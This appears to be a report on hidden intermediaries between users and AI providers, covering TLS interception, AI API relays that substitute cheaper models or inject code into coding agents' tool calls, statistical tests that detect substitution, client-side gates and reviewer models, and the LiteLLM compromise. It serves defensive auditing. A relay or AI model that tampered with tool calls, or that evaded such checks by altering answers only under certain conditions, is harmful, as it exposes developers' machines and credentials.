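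Planted credentials help a little, but they reveal copying only if someone uses them. Liu and colleagues detected the 17 free relays in their study because somebody tried the keys. An operator who saved the keys for later, or sold them to a buyer who did, would have looked honest. Source code and business documents are even harder to use as bait, because someone can read them without doing anything the owner could notice.

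About 13 gigabytes of other people's prompts and answers passed through Liu and colleagues' own decoys, and the users would have seen little sign of it. According to Crosley, the researchers kept only summary figures and scrambled fingerprints of the data, but the users had no say in that choice.

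## Testing for interference from outside

An assessor usually can't look inside a relay or an inspection proxy, and has to rely on what reaches the user and the server. The user can examine certificates and answers, and the server can examine the incoming connection. Neither test needs the intermediary's cooperation, but each detects only certain kinds of interference, and passing it is no evidence that other kinds are absent.

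### The certificate chain and the root store

The quickest check is to open the browser's certificate viewer and read the name at the top of the chain. On a laptop with Superfish, that name would have been Superfish's on every https site. With an inspection proxy, it is the employer's or security product's name. If the name is unfamiliar, the user can check the same site's certificate from a phone on a mobile network. A different certificate proves little, because large sites use several, but a root that only the laptop trusts is good evidence of interception.

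The assessor should check the AI provider's own address, not just any website, since organisations often exempt some sites from inspection. Comparing the root store with that of a clean installation is also worthwhile, because it finds roots that no running program uses, such as the one Superfish left behind. Neither check finds a relay, which shows up only in the client's settings.

An administrator can also test how carefully an inspection proxy checks websites' certificates. Durumeric and colleagues set up a website that presented expired, self-signed and wrongly signed certificates, along with some signed by roots whose private keys had become public, including Superfish's. They visited it through each product and found that certificate checking was broken in three of the twelve corporate appliances. Public test sites now offer similar checks. These tests work because an inspection proxy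 will connect to whatever site the browser requests. A relay normally connects only to providers its operator has chosen, so its customers can't point it at a test site.

### What the server can see

When traffic passes through an inspection proxy, the website receives the proxy's connection instead of the browser's, and it can sometimes detect the difference. The first message of a TLS connection lists the protocol version, encryption methods and optional features that the sender supports. These lists differ between browsers because browsers use different TLS software. Once the connection is open, the browser sends a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the browser and its version.

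An inspection proxy typically forwards the browser's User-Agent header but opens its own TLS connection to the server. The server then receives a request with a header that identifies the browser as Firefox, for example, but a TLS handshake that Firefox could not have produced.

Durumeric and colleagues collected 874 of these opening messages from different versions of the main browsers and wrote rules for what each browser could not have sent. For instance, none of the four browsers they studied had ever supported a feature called Heartbeat, but 82 percent of the intercepted connections offered it. They avoided rules that an unusual but genuine browser might break, so they did not treat a missing encryption method as evidence of interception, because users can switch methods off.

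They also recorded the opening messages of 104 interception products. Each was unique, except for those of eight pieces of unwanted software built on Komodia's engine. So a server could have recognised Superfish's family of software, but not which program in that family was on the laptop.

The method misses a proxy that copies the browser's settings. To estimate how often the method fails, Durumeric and colleagues looked for headers that company proxies add to requests. They found these headers on 1.6 percent of connections to shopping sites where the opening message had looked normal. Elsewhere they give 1.6 percent as a share of intercepted connections only, which fits better with their conclusion that the method catches the vast majority of them.

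Programs that falsely identify themselves as browsers, such as those that try stolen passwords in bulk, cause false alarms. In the raw count at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, 31 percent of connections appeared to be intercepted. Durumeric and colleagues attributed much of that to such programs.

An AI provider could in principle use the same method for coding agents, but it would need new rules because the published ones describe browsers from 2016 and earlier. The method would not help much with relays, because a relay is itself the provider's customer and the provider has no reason to expect a different program at the other end. Even with an inspection proxy, a mismatch wouldn't show whether the user's employer or an attacker had installed the proxy.

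### Comparing answers with the official service

Customers of a relay therefore have to test the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated six ways to do this, ranging from asking the model to identify itself to comparing large samples of text. It describes detection from answers alone as challenging.

The simplest useful test is Wu and colleagues' accuracy comparison, with the same settings on both sides and fresh official answers. They measured its sensitivity by mixing official answers with a cheaper model's in known proportions. The table shows how often the test raised a flag in 1,000 simulations of each mixture.

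| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

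The test never raised a flag when no answers were replaced. The last row is the worrying one, because an operator who wants to save money would naturally substitute a related model. A relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra traffic to GPT-6 Luna would pass this test 96 percent of the time. These figures overstate how well the test works, since Wu and colleagues had chosen questions that the same substitutes tended to get wrong.

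#### Whether two services give the same range of answers

An accuracy test needs questions with known answers, which many real tasks don't have. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid this problem by testing whether a service's answers vary in the same way as the reference model's.

The auditor collects a sample from each and calculates:

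```
difference =   average similarity within the reference sample
             + average similarity within the service's sample
             - 2 x average similarity between the two samples
```

If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. To check whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples differ by at least as much.

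The test uses a crude measure of similarity, counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. This measure needed fewer samples than the more elaborate ones Gao and colleagues tried. With 25 prompts, ten answers to each prompt from each side and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for models that had been compressed to save computing power or that added a hidden watermark to their text. It was much weaker at detecting a slight reduction in numerical precision. It detected every swap between different models, except within Meta's Llama family, where the rate for some pairs was about 75 percent.

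Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the model Meta had published, some by about as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, which was among the companies tested and passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say the company did not see the results before publication.

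For an open model like Llama, the auditor can run the published version as the reference. For Claude or GPT, the reference has to come from the official service, so the auditor needs an account there. An auditor without one can still compare a relay's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but not whether the relay was already interfering when the earlier answers were collected.

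A related test ranks the service's answer against answers from a local copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this typically takes about 100 local answers for each prompt, along with the local model's probabilities for each token. Only the provider can therefore run the test on a closed model.

Honest services also differ from one another because they run the same model on different equipment and with different settings, so a test that treats every difference as suspicious will wrongly flag honest operators. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce at any ordinary temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the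 time in 13 of 16 test conditions. These results are for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

#### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts to tell models apart. Most models know common facts, so those don't help, and a model asked about something too obscure gives a different answer each time. For some questions between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. A repeated mistake is as useful as a correct answer because the test measures agreement with the official service, not accuracy.

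The test has three steps:

1. Ask the official service to propose obscure numerical facts, then ask about each one again with different wording and settings. Keep only the questions that always get the same answer.
2. Put those questions to the official service once more and count how often it now disagrees with itself. Use a cautious upper estimate of that rate as the allowance for ordinary variation.
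3. Put the questions to the relay, and flag it if it disagrees with the stored answers more often than the allowance can readily explain.

If the official service's own answers differ on 10 of 100 repeated questions, the upper estimate of its disagreement rate is about 19 percent. The test then flags a relay only if its answers differ from the official ones on at least 27 of 100 questions. This wide margin makes the test less likely to flag an honest relay by mistake, but it also means the test misses small differences.

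In trials with 16 services, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions that an operator would have had reason to attempt. They raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been substituted, or in another 30 such comparisons with changed prompts and settings. If all 46 comparisons were independent, these results would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 6 percent. In simulations of relays that substitute only some of the time, detection reached 95 percent with as little as 15 percent of requests going to another model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents once the questions were ready.

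Fang and colleagues also audited 28 services on six platforms and flagged seven. They don't guarantee results for a relay that recognises the test questions, which is partly why they generate new questions that resemble ordinary requests.

### What a difference proves

A statistically sound difference shows that the relay's service was not the same as the official one under those settings on that day. It doesn't show which model answered or what caused the difference, because added instructions, reduced reasoning, stored answers and a stricter refusal policy can all change the results.

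The kind of error can help narrow down the cause of a difference. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests through one cheap relay, but only one through the official service. The relay failed the test only when refusals counted as wrong answers. This looks more like the effect of a filter or an extra instruction than of a weaker model, though it doesn't prove either explanation.

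Wu and colleagues advise saving the responses and repeating a comparison under the same conditions, with fresh official answers, before changing any settings. Results can change between runs, and several relays gained or lost a flag when Wu and colleagues retested them. A customer deciding only whether to keep a relay may not need to know the cause, since a service that does worse than the official one is a poor purchase whatever the reason, but an accusation of fraud needs much more evidence.

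Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The last row of the table above shows how much substitution can go unnoticed. The tests also all concern the model's answers in general, so a relay could pass every one and still alter a single tool call.

### How many probes a test needs

To look for rare alterations, an assessor can send test requests, or probes, and examine each answer. If a relay alters a share *p* of answers at random, the chance that one probe comes back unaltered is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* probes all do is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

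```
chance of catching at least one = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

| Share of answers altered | Probes for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If software alters a random fraction *p* of probes, an assessor needs about 3 divided by *p* probes for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one alteration. After 300 clean probes, the assessor can rule out a random alteration rate above about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A trial of 100 probes would miss a 1 percent rate more than a third of the time.

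The formula assumes that the assessor recognises an altered answer on sight. This is reasonable when the alteration is a command that contacts a stranger's server from inside a sandbox. If the assessor recognises only half the alterations, detecting a 1 percent rate takes about 600 probes. The formula doesn't apply to model substitution because, as *API-TAIL* points out, nobody can see partial substitution in a single answer. The number of probes needed to detect substitution depends on how much the two models differ, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates that number from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

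The more serious assumption is that answers are altered at random. Liu and colleagues found two relays that injected code only under certain conditions. If such conditions never occur during the test, even 3,000 probes will find no altered answers. A clean result therefore supports conclusions only about traffic like the test traffic. Testing with the same agent, account and kind of project as in real use makes the result more relevant, but the assessor still can't know which conditions the test left out.

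### Checks on the client

Checking every tool call before the client executes it can catch tampering that a trial of the relay missed. Coding agents need such checks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* found that four widely used agents stopped none of the altered answers they received, and that added safeguards helped in part.

The table combines those results with tests by Liu and colleagues, whose figures Crosley reports in detail.

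| Safeguard | Purpose | Altered calls caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate that blocks by default (Liu and colleagues) | Refuse downloads and installations from sources nobody has approved | All, but none once the attacker knew about the gate | Blocked 1.0% of harmless commands |
| Allowlist (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*) | Permit only approved domains and packages | 31–44% | 30–44% of the blocked calls were harmless |
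| Review by a second model (same study) | Judge whether a call fits the task | 39–64% | 9–53% of the blocked calls were harmless |
| Anomaly screening (Liu and colleagues) | Flag calls that look unusual | 89% of plain alterations, about half of two subtler kinds | Flagged 6.7% of harmless calls |
| Append-only log (Liu and colleagues) | Establish afterwards what arrived | None | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry |

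#### Policy gates and allowlists

The first two rows describe nearly the same safeguard with very different results. Liu and colleagues tested their gate on 1,000 altered commands that they had generated themselves, all of the two kinds it was meant to stop. The other study used a wider range of harmful changes, including faulty code, which a list of approved domains and packages can't detect. The lower figures are probably the better guide to how well such a list protects a coding agent overall.

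Liu and colleagues call the gate coarse but still consider it the strongest control a user can put in place immediately. Its mistakes are easy to understand and fix, because every harmless command it blocked was a download from an alternative site that was not on the list.

A gate must also block the call when it fails. Crosley warns that in Claude Code, a gate that crashes or times out doesn't stop the call, and that a mistyped path in the settings can disable the gate without warning. An administrator should write the gate to refuse anything it can't interpret and confirm that it runs.

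A narrower rule is to reject every tool call that comes back after the client has switched tools off. This rule doesn't require judging whether the call is dangerous.

#### Anomaly screening

Screening scores each call on visible features, such as risky command patterns, without an original to compare it with. If an agent makes 300 harmless tool calls in a day, the gate would block about three and screening would flag about 20. People who see 20 false alarms a day tend to stop reading them. Liu and colleagues could reduce screening's false-alarm rate to 1 percent, but screening then caught only 43.5 percent of plain alterations and almost none of one subtler kind. They recommend using screening to decide which calls to review first.

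#### Review by a second model

A second model that reviews calls can take into account what the developer asked for, which an allowlist can't, and the best reviewers caught more altered calls than the allowlist did. Results varied widely by model. One reviewer caught about as many altered calls as the others in some tests, but more than half of the calls it blocked were harmless. That share would be much higher in ordinary use, because every test run contained an altered call and most real sessions don't.

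The client has to connect to the reviewer directly. In the same study, the agents' built-in reviews sent their requests through the relay under test and stopped nothing. A separate connection avoids the relay but gives a second company access to the developer's work.

#### Append-only logs

A log that a program can add to but not alter lets an investigator find out which sessions went through a relay that later proved dishonest, and which credentials they exposed, but it doesn't prevent attacks. Crosley advises removing secrets from entries before writing them and storing the log where the relay can't reach it. Like any check on the client, a log can't show what the model wrote, so Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their answers.

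#### Secrets in the request

All these safeguards examine what comes back from the relay. Xie and colleagues point out that such checks can't protect secrets in the request, since the relay has read those before the answer arrives. The user can keep information from the relay only by not sending it. Crosley suggests keeping credentials out of the agent's context where possible, limiting what each credential can do, and replacing any that have passed through a relay the user later distrusts.

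## Deciding whether an intermediary may stay

An intermediary can be a risk even if it has done nothing wrong, and many are there because somebody needed them. The decision to keep one depends on whether its work justifies its access and how well its operators protect that access.

### The case for keeping one

Bursztein, in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, explains that antivirus programs and some corporate firewalls intercept traffic to detect malware and stolen files, which encryption hides along with private messages. A firewall that can't decrypt a connection can't recognise a malicious download or a customer list being sent out of the company.

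The US National Security Agency (NSA) accepted this case in a 2019 advisory on managing the risks of inspection. *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (Schneier, 2019) quotes the advisory as saying that inspection gives security products at the edge of a network more visibility, and that the new risks, "while not inconsequential, do have mitigations". CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) recommends the advisory to administrators.

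The same reasoning applies to AI models. Employees paste documents into prompts, and a coding agent may send files that nobody chose to send. A company has good reason to check what it sends to a provider for card numbers or medical records, and it may also want to filter unsafe content out of the answers.

The main argument for relays is that they make keys easier to manage. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes how, in LiteLLM, an administrator stores the providers' real keys in the relay and issues virtual keys to use in their place. The relay checks the virtual key, applies limits and forwards the request. If someone steals a laptop, the administrator can cancel one virtual key rather than replace a provider key that had been copied onto 200 laptops.

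Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that LiteLLM lets developers reach many providers through one format, so they can change provider or spread the load without rewriting code. LiteLLM can also switch to a second provider when the first is down. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* advertises a paid edition with audit logs, spend tracking and guardrails, which filter prompts and answers.

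These jobs need very different amounts of access:

| Job | Does it need to read the text? | Does it need to change the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and data-loss inspection | Yes | Only to block or remove something |
| Filtering unsafe content | Yes | Only to block or remove something |
| Central keys and budgets | No, token counts are enough | No |
| Fallback between providers | Only to translate formats | Only to translate formats |
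| Audit log | Only if the log must contain the text | No |

An ordinary relay gets full access whichever of these jobs it does, so a company that wants it only for budgets gives it far more access than it needs.

Some inspection could also happen without interception. Durumeric and colleagues urge antivirus makers to reconsider intercepting traffic, because a program on the laptop can already read its files and the browser's memory. An AI client could similarly check a prompt for card numbers before encrypting it, with no added root. That check would cover only the clients that include it, whereas a network proxy covers every program that accepts its root, which is a real advantage for a company with many different AI tools.

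### What inspection did to the connections it protected

When Durumeric and colleagues measured the effect of inspection products in 2015 and 2016, they found that even products with good purposes could be insecure. They examined 7.75 billion connections at three places and compared the encryption each interceptor offered with what the user's own browser would have offered. The last three columns show shares of the intercepted connections.

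| Where | Intercepted | Less secure | Severely broken | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

"Severely broken" means that an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt the connection.

The study's introduction gives higher figures than the table for connections that became less secure (97, 32 and 54 percent), but the study's breakdown by security grade adds up to the table's figures. Bursztein, a co-author, also uses the table's figures for Firefox and Cloudflare. For shopping sites he gives 62.3 percent, which is the study's figure for corporate appliances alone.

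The corporate proxy figures are the most worrying for an employer. Of the shopping-site connections that carried a company proxy's header, 62.3 percent were less secure and 58.1 percent were severely broken. In the Firefox data, Durumeric and colleagues found that interception had worsened security at 24 of 25 networks with high interception rates, mostly banks, government agencies and schools or universities.

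Antivirus programs accounted for 58 percent of the intercepted shopping-site traffic whose interceptor the researchers could identify. Corporate proxies accounted for 35 percent, and malware, in which the researchers included Superfish, for only 1 percent. Of 20 security products for personal computers, 18 reduced the security of connections.

Browsers and inspection products have both changed since 2016, so these rates are not an estimate for today. The study also counted weakened connections but not the malware or leaks that inspection stopped, so it can't show that inspection did more harm than good.

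It does show that much of the harm was avoidable. Many of the products supported safer settings than their defaults, and the one corporate appliance with a top grade copied the browser's choice of encryption methods. An administrator could keep the benefit and remove much of the harm by changing the settings, if it was possible to work out how, but one Cisco appliance offered only an unexplained text box.

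Even a well-configured proxy removes some protection, because a browser can't run its extra checks on a certificate it never receives. None of the products that Durumeric and colleagues tested ran those checks for the browser. One proposed extension to TLS would make the proxy identify itself to the browser and report details of its connection to the website. Standards groups had been very hostile to such ideas.

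#### Limiting the inspection root

The NSA worried most about the root. According to the passage Schneier quotes, an attacker who takes over the inspection system's certification authority can issue certificates that every managed device trusts, and could also sign malicious programs.

PKI Solutions quotes the agency's recommendation that the proxy's authority issue certificates only for identifying web servers, which would make its signature on a program useless. The agency also recommends that the authority's own certificate carry name constraints, the optional limits on which names an authority may certify, so that it can't impersonate the company's internal services. PKI Solutions finds the guidance useful but thinks it may be hard to follow in practice. An assessor can at least read the root's certificate to see whether it has any limits.

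### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

The best-documented failure of an honest AI relay began when LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses, without specifying a fixed version. Attackers had compromised Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that every build step shared one environment, which permanently held the passwords for publishing new releases. The scanner could therefore read them.

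On 24 March 2026 the attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which developers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the added code collected: cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and whatever else it found in the settings where programs usually keep secrets. The code sent all this to a fake LiteLLM web address.

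LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the evidence better. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 downloads even if every install had fetched a malicious version.

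PyPI calculates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations at the time took whatever version was newest, and these were the installations at risk. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image (a package of the relay and everything it needs) were safe, because the image fixes the version of each component. Customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service were also safe.

Some people received the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers include LiteLLM as a component. An assessor who lists only the relays that a company runs on purpose will miss copies installed this way.

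PyPI recommends two defences:

- A lock file records the exact version of every component together with a checksum, so that an installation can't silently pick up new code.
- A cooldown makes the installer refuse any package published in, say, the past three days. That would have kept out both malicious versions, which PyPI had quarantined within hours.

### A flaw in the relay's key check

An intermediary locked to one version stays on that version even after someone finds a flaw in it. In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how its relay checks a caller's key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) warns that an attacker with no account could read and possibly change the relay's database, and so gain access to the credentials the relay manages.

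The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to lock their installations to a version it had checked, such as 1.82.6, and then released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Neither version contained the malicious code, but both had this flaw. Dholakia and Jaff also said in March that, as far as their investigation showed, nobody could attack the relay without credentials. A company that followed LiteLLM's advice and then stopped monitoring for new problems was exposed a month later.

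LiteLLM had a fix ready when it published its warning on 20 April. On 24 April the warning reached GitHub's public database, which many companies' alert systems read. Clark, whose employer Sysdig sells security software, reports that the first attack his team saw came 36 hours and 7 minutes later. The attacker immediately targeted the three parts of LiteLLM's database that hold secrets.

The extent of the damage is less clear. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* says attackers used the flaw to access sensitive tables, but Clark saw nobody use a stolen key and says he has not confirmed a compromise. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) records that CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws under attack on 8 May, with a fix due by 11 May. Help Net Security reports that CISA added another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, a month later.

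Clark says relays attract attackers because one stored record can hold an OpenAI key with a monthly limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, or an Anthropic key with administrator rights. Relays are useful because they store keys in one place, which also makes them worth attacking. He advises companies to keep relays on an internal network or behind a second system that authenticates every caller. A relay that serves Cursor must be reachable from outside, so it needs the second system.

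### One compromised component and one shared key

| | Superfish's private key | The malicious LiteLLM releases |
|---|---|---|
| What people shared | The same key on every laptop with the first version | The same malicious code |
| Who could exploit it | Anyone with the key who got between a laptop and a website | Whoever received the stolen credentials |
| What was exposed | The owner's web traffic | Credentials on the affected machine |
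| How long the danger lasted | Until someone deleted the root | Until someone replaced the credentials |

In both cases, a single fault outside customers' control put many of them at risk at once. Many did not know they depended on the part that failed. Lenovo's buyers had never heard of Komodia, and some of LiteLLM's victims had installed a different program.

The Superfish and LiteLLM incidents differ in the secrets they exposed. Superfish's single key worked against every affected laptop, while each LiteLLM victim lost different credentials, which gave a thief no power over another victim's relay. But cleanup was simpler for Lenovo's customers, who could all delete the same root certificate. Each company that installed a malicious LiteLLM release had to work out which secrets had been on the machine and replace them one by one.

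The April flaw resembles Superfish even less. Relays shared the faulty code but not their databases, so an attacker had to reach each one separately, and those on closed networks were much harder to reach.

### What the FTC required of Lenovo

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2017), which settled its case against Lenovo, is a useful starting point for deciding what to ask of an intermediary, because Lenovo had preinstalled one without checking it. The order bars Lenovo from misrepresenting what certain preinstalled software does, including how much of people's information it sends elsewhere.

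The order requires the owner's consent before such software first runs. Lenovo or the supplier must explain, in a notice separate from any licence agreement or privacy policy, which kinds of information the program will send, which third parties will get them and why. The owner must then actively agree, so Superfish's pop-up, which counted closing the window as agreement, would fail. The owner must also have an effective way to stop *all* of the program's operations, so an opt-out that stops only the ads is not enough.

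Lenovo must also run a written security programme with a named person in charge. It must test its safeguards regularly, choose suppliers that can keep software secure, and require them by contract to do so. An independent professional assesses the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

An assessor shouldn't copy the order word for word, because it has two gaps. Its consent rules exempt antivirus programs, parental controls and other security software, even though these often intercept traffic. Lenovo's security programme must still cover them. The order also doesn't apply at all to computers sold specifically to companies with more than 1,000 employees.

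The other gap is surprising given what Superfish did. The order requires a consent notice to cover advertising and the sending of information, but not decryption. A program that decrypted every connection but sent very little information could meet the consent terms without telling the owner about the interception. An assessor therefore also has to ask what the software *can* read.

### The questions applied to one gateway

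Northquay, a fictional shipping company with 900 employees, runs a relay called the gateway for 120 developers with coding agents and for an office chat assistant. These clients can connect only to the gateway. It holds keys to two providers, gives each team a budget, blocks prompts that contain card numbers and stores every prompt and answer for a year. The staff handbook says that Northquay "monitors AI costs". The platform team fetches the newest release of the gateway software whenever it rebuilds the system.

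| Question | Answer at Northquay | Condition for keeping the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Did people learn about it before first use, outside a general policy? | No, the handbook is the only notice | Show a short notice at first login |
| Is the description accurate? | No, it leaves out a year of stored conversations | Say what the gateway reads, keeps and blocks |
| Does its work need all the access it has? | The card filter has to read prompts, but budgets don't need stored text | Keep token counts for a year and text for two weeks |
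| Does opting out end its access? | Nobody can opt out | Offer a separate route for confidential matters |
| Did anyone review the supplier? | No, each rebuild trusts the newest release | Lock versions and read security warnings daily |
| Who is responsible for its security? | The platform team, informally | Name one person and list the tests they run |
| Has an outsider checked it? | No | Commission a check now and after major changes |

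An employee's consent means less than a laptop buyer's. Employees can hardly refuse the only AI tool their company provides, so clicking "I agree" would add little. An accurate notice is more useful because it at least lets them decide what to type.

The opt-out also needs adapting. Letting any developer bypass the gateway would defeat the card filter. But an employee who wants help drafting a complaint about a manager shouldn't have to leave the text in a log that the platform team can read. Northquay could give the chat assistant a separate route that skips the gateway and stores no text. It should then test the route by sending a prompt with an unusual phrase and searching the gateway's log for that phrase. Lenovo's review of VisualDiscovery's opt-out apparently included no such test.

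Audits every two years are too slow for this kind of software. The malicious releases, the April flaw and the flaw that CISA listed in June all fell within 76 days. An outside auditor can check whether Northquay has someone who reads security warnings and acts on them, but most of the protection comes from reading them daily. Northquay also has to install fixes quickly while keeping versions locked. PyPI suggests pairing a cooldown with a scanner for known flaws, and notes that two common update tools already skip the cooldown for security fixes.

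Based on these answers, the gateway should stay for the chat assistant once Northquay has corrected the notice, shortened the storage period and locked the versions. The card filter is a good reason for the gateway to read prompts. If Northquay had wanted the gateway only for budgets, the case would be much weaker.

An attacker could compromise even a gateway that passed all seven questions, and then alter a tool call on its way to a developer's laptop. Northquay should therefore let its coding agents use the gateway only if each laptop also has a policy gate that checks their tool calls. If the company won't put a policy gate on every laptop, the agents should connect directly to the provider and do without the gateway's filter.

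#### What the law requires people to be told

The Lenovo order binds only Lenovo. It rests on a general federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, as the FTC (2017) explained in replies to public comments on the settlement. That ban could apply to a company that hid an AI relay from its customers, much as Lenovo allegedly hid Superfish's interception. But it works case by case and doesn't create a standing duty to name every intermediary between a user and a model.

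Privacy law can go further where prompts contain personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires organisations to tell people which recipients, or at least which kinds of recipient, get their data. A relay's operator will often count as a recipient. A notice that mentions only "IT service providers" may satisfy that rule without revealing that a relay exists, so an assessor should ask for the recipients' names whatever the law requires. Contracts with customers may also restrict who can handle their data, so the company's lawyers should check them before the company uses an outside relay.

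### Removing an intermediary completely

Uninstalling Superfish left its root certificate behind, so the CERT Coordination Center pointed owners to separate instructions for deleting the certificate from Windows and from Firefox, which keeps its own root store. Removing an AI intermediary also takes several steps, of which deleting the program is the least important.

| What to withdraw | Where it may remain | How to confirm that it has gone |
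|---|---|---|
| Root certificates | The system's root store, Firefox's, and any list of roots that a client reads | The device rejects a certificate signed by the old root |
| Endpoint settings | Each client, background agents, and settings that an administrator distributes | The network log shows no connections to the old address |
| Provider keys | The relay's database, its backups and its configuration | The provider refuses the old key |
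| Virtual keys | Laptops, scripts and automated build systems | Any relay still running refuses them |
| Other secrets that passed through | Prompts, tool results and stored conversations | The service that issued each secret refuses it |
| Stored logs | The relay, its backups and any company that received copies | Only the operator can confirm this |
| The relay software | Other programs that include it, and old container images | A search of installed components finds no copies |

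In a planned removal, the administrator should first point the clients at their new destination and lift any rule that allows them to connect only to the relay. Otherwise the clients will stop working when the relay does. Next, the administrator should cancel the keys and then delete the root certificate.

After a suspected compromise, cancelling the keys comes first, even if it interrupts people's work. A stolen copy of a key works until the provider cancels it, even if the key has been deleted from the relay. Clark notes that LiteLLM doesn't by default tie its virtual keys to a particular network address, so a thief can use them from anywhere that can reach the relay. He recommends replacing every credential that a vulnerable, internet-facing relay had stored, even without proof that anyone took it, and then watching the providers' bills for requests from unfamiliar addresses. The watching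 should continue for a while because, as PyPI points out, a thief can hold a long-lived credential and use it much later.

LiteLLM gives similarly broad advice to anyone who installed one of the March releases, which is to treat every credential on that machine as stolen, including those unrelated to AI. Removing the package doesn't make stolen credentials safe to use again.

A company should delete the relay's logs last, because investigators may have no other record of which sessions used the relay and which secrets those sessions contained. LiteLLM likewise advises affected companies to preserve evidence if they are investigating. After any investigation, a company can erase the logs on a relay it runs and let the backups expire on a known date. If an outside operator runs the relay, the company can only ask for written confirmation of deletion, so it has good reason to agree on a retention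 limit before sending the operator any conversations.

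## Signing requests and answers across an intermediary

Northquay needs a policy gate on every laptop to check whether a tool call looks acceptable, because the laptop can't verify that the model wrote it. If the provider signed each answer, the client could check the signature before running anything. A relay could still read the answer, but any change to it would make the signature check fail.

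### How email servers sign messages

An email usually passes through several servers, each of which can read and alter it. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets the sender's organisation sign the message anyway. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. The sending server computes a hash of the message body. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one.
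2. The server signs that hash together with chosen header lines, such as the sender and subject, and adds the signature as another header line.
3. The receiving server looks up the public key in the internet's name directory, under the signer's own domain.
4. It recomputes the hash from the message it received and checks the signature.

DKIM needs no certification authority and no help from the servers between sender and recipient. Some of those servers make small changes, such as wrapping a long header line, so the standard offers two forms of canonicalisation, which reduces equivalent versions of a text to one standard form before hashing. The "simple" form tolerates almost no change, while the "relaxed" form ignores most differences in spacing and in the capitalisation of header names.

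A sender can also sign the absence of a header line by listing the header line's name when the message has no such line. If someone adds that line later, the signature check fails.

DKIM doesn't require a receiving server to reject a message that fails the signature check. This is sensible for email, where a harmless server may have broken the signature and a person will usually read the message before acting on it. The same rule would be dangerous for an agent, because the signature would give no protection if the agent ran a tool call after a failed check.

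### Why signing the raw bytes fails

*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) explains why signing the exact bytes the provider sends, the obvious scheme for a model's answer, doesn't work for web traffic in general. The web's rules allow intermediaries to reorder header lines, combine them and convert messages between protocol versions, and sometimes require such changes. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so an honest relay's changes would fail the check just as tampering would.

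In the standard by Backman and colleagues, the signer and the verifier each build the text to be signed from their own copy of the message, using strict rules that remove harmless differences between the copies. The signer also chooses which parts of the message to cover, because Backman and colleagues think it impractical to define harmless changes for every application.

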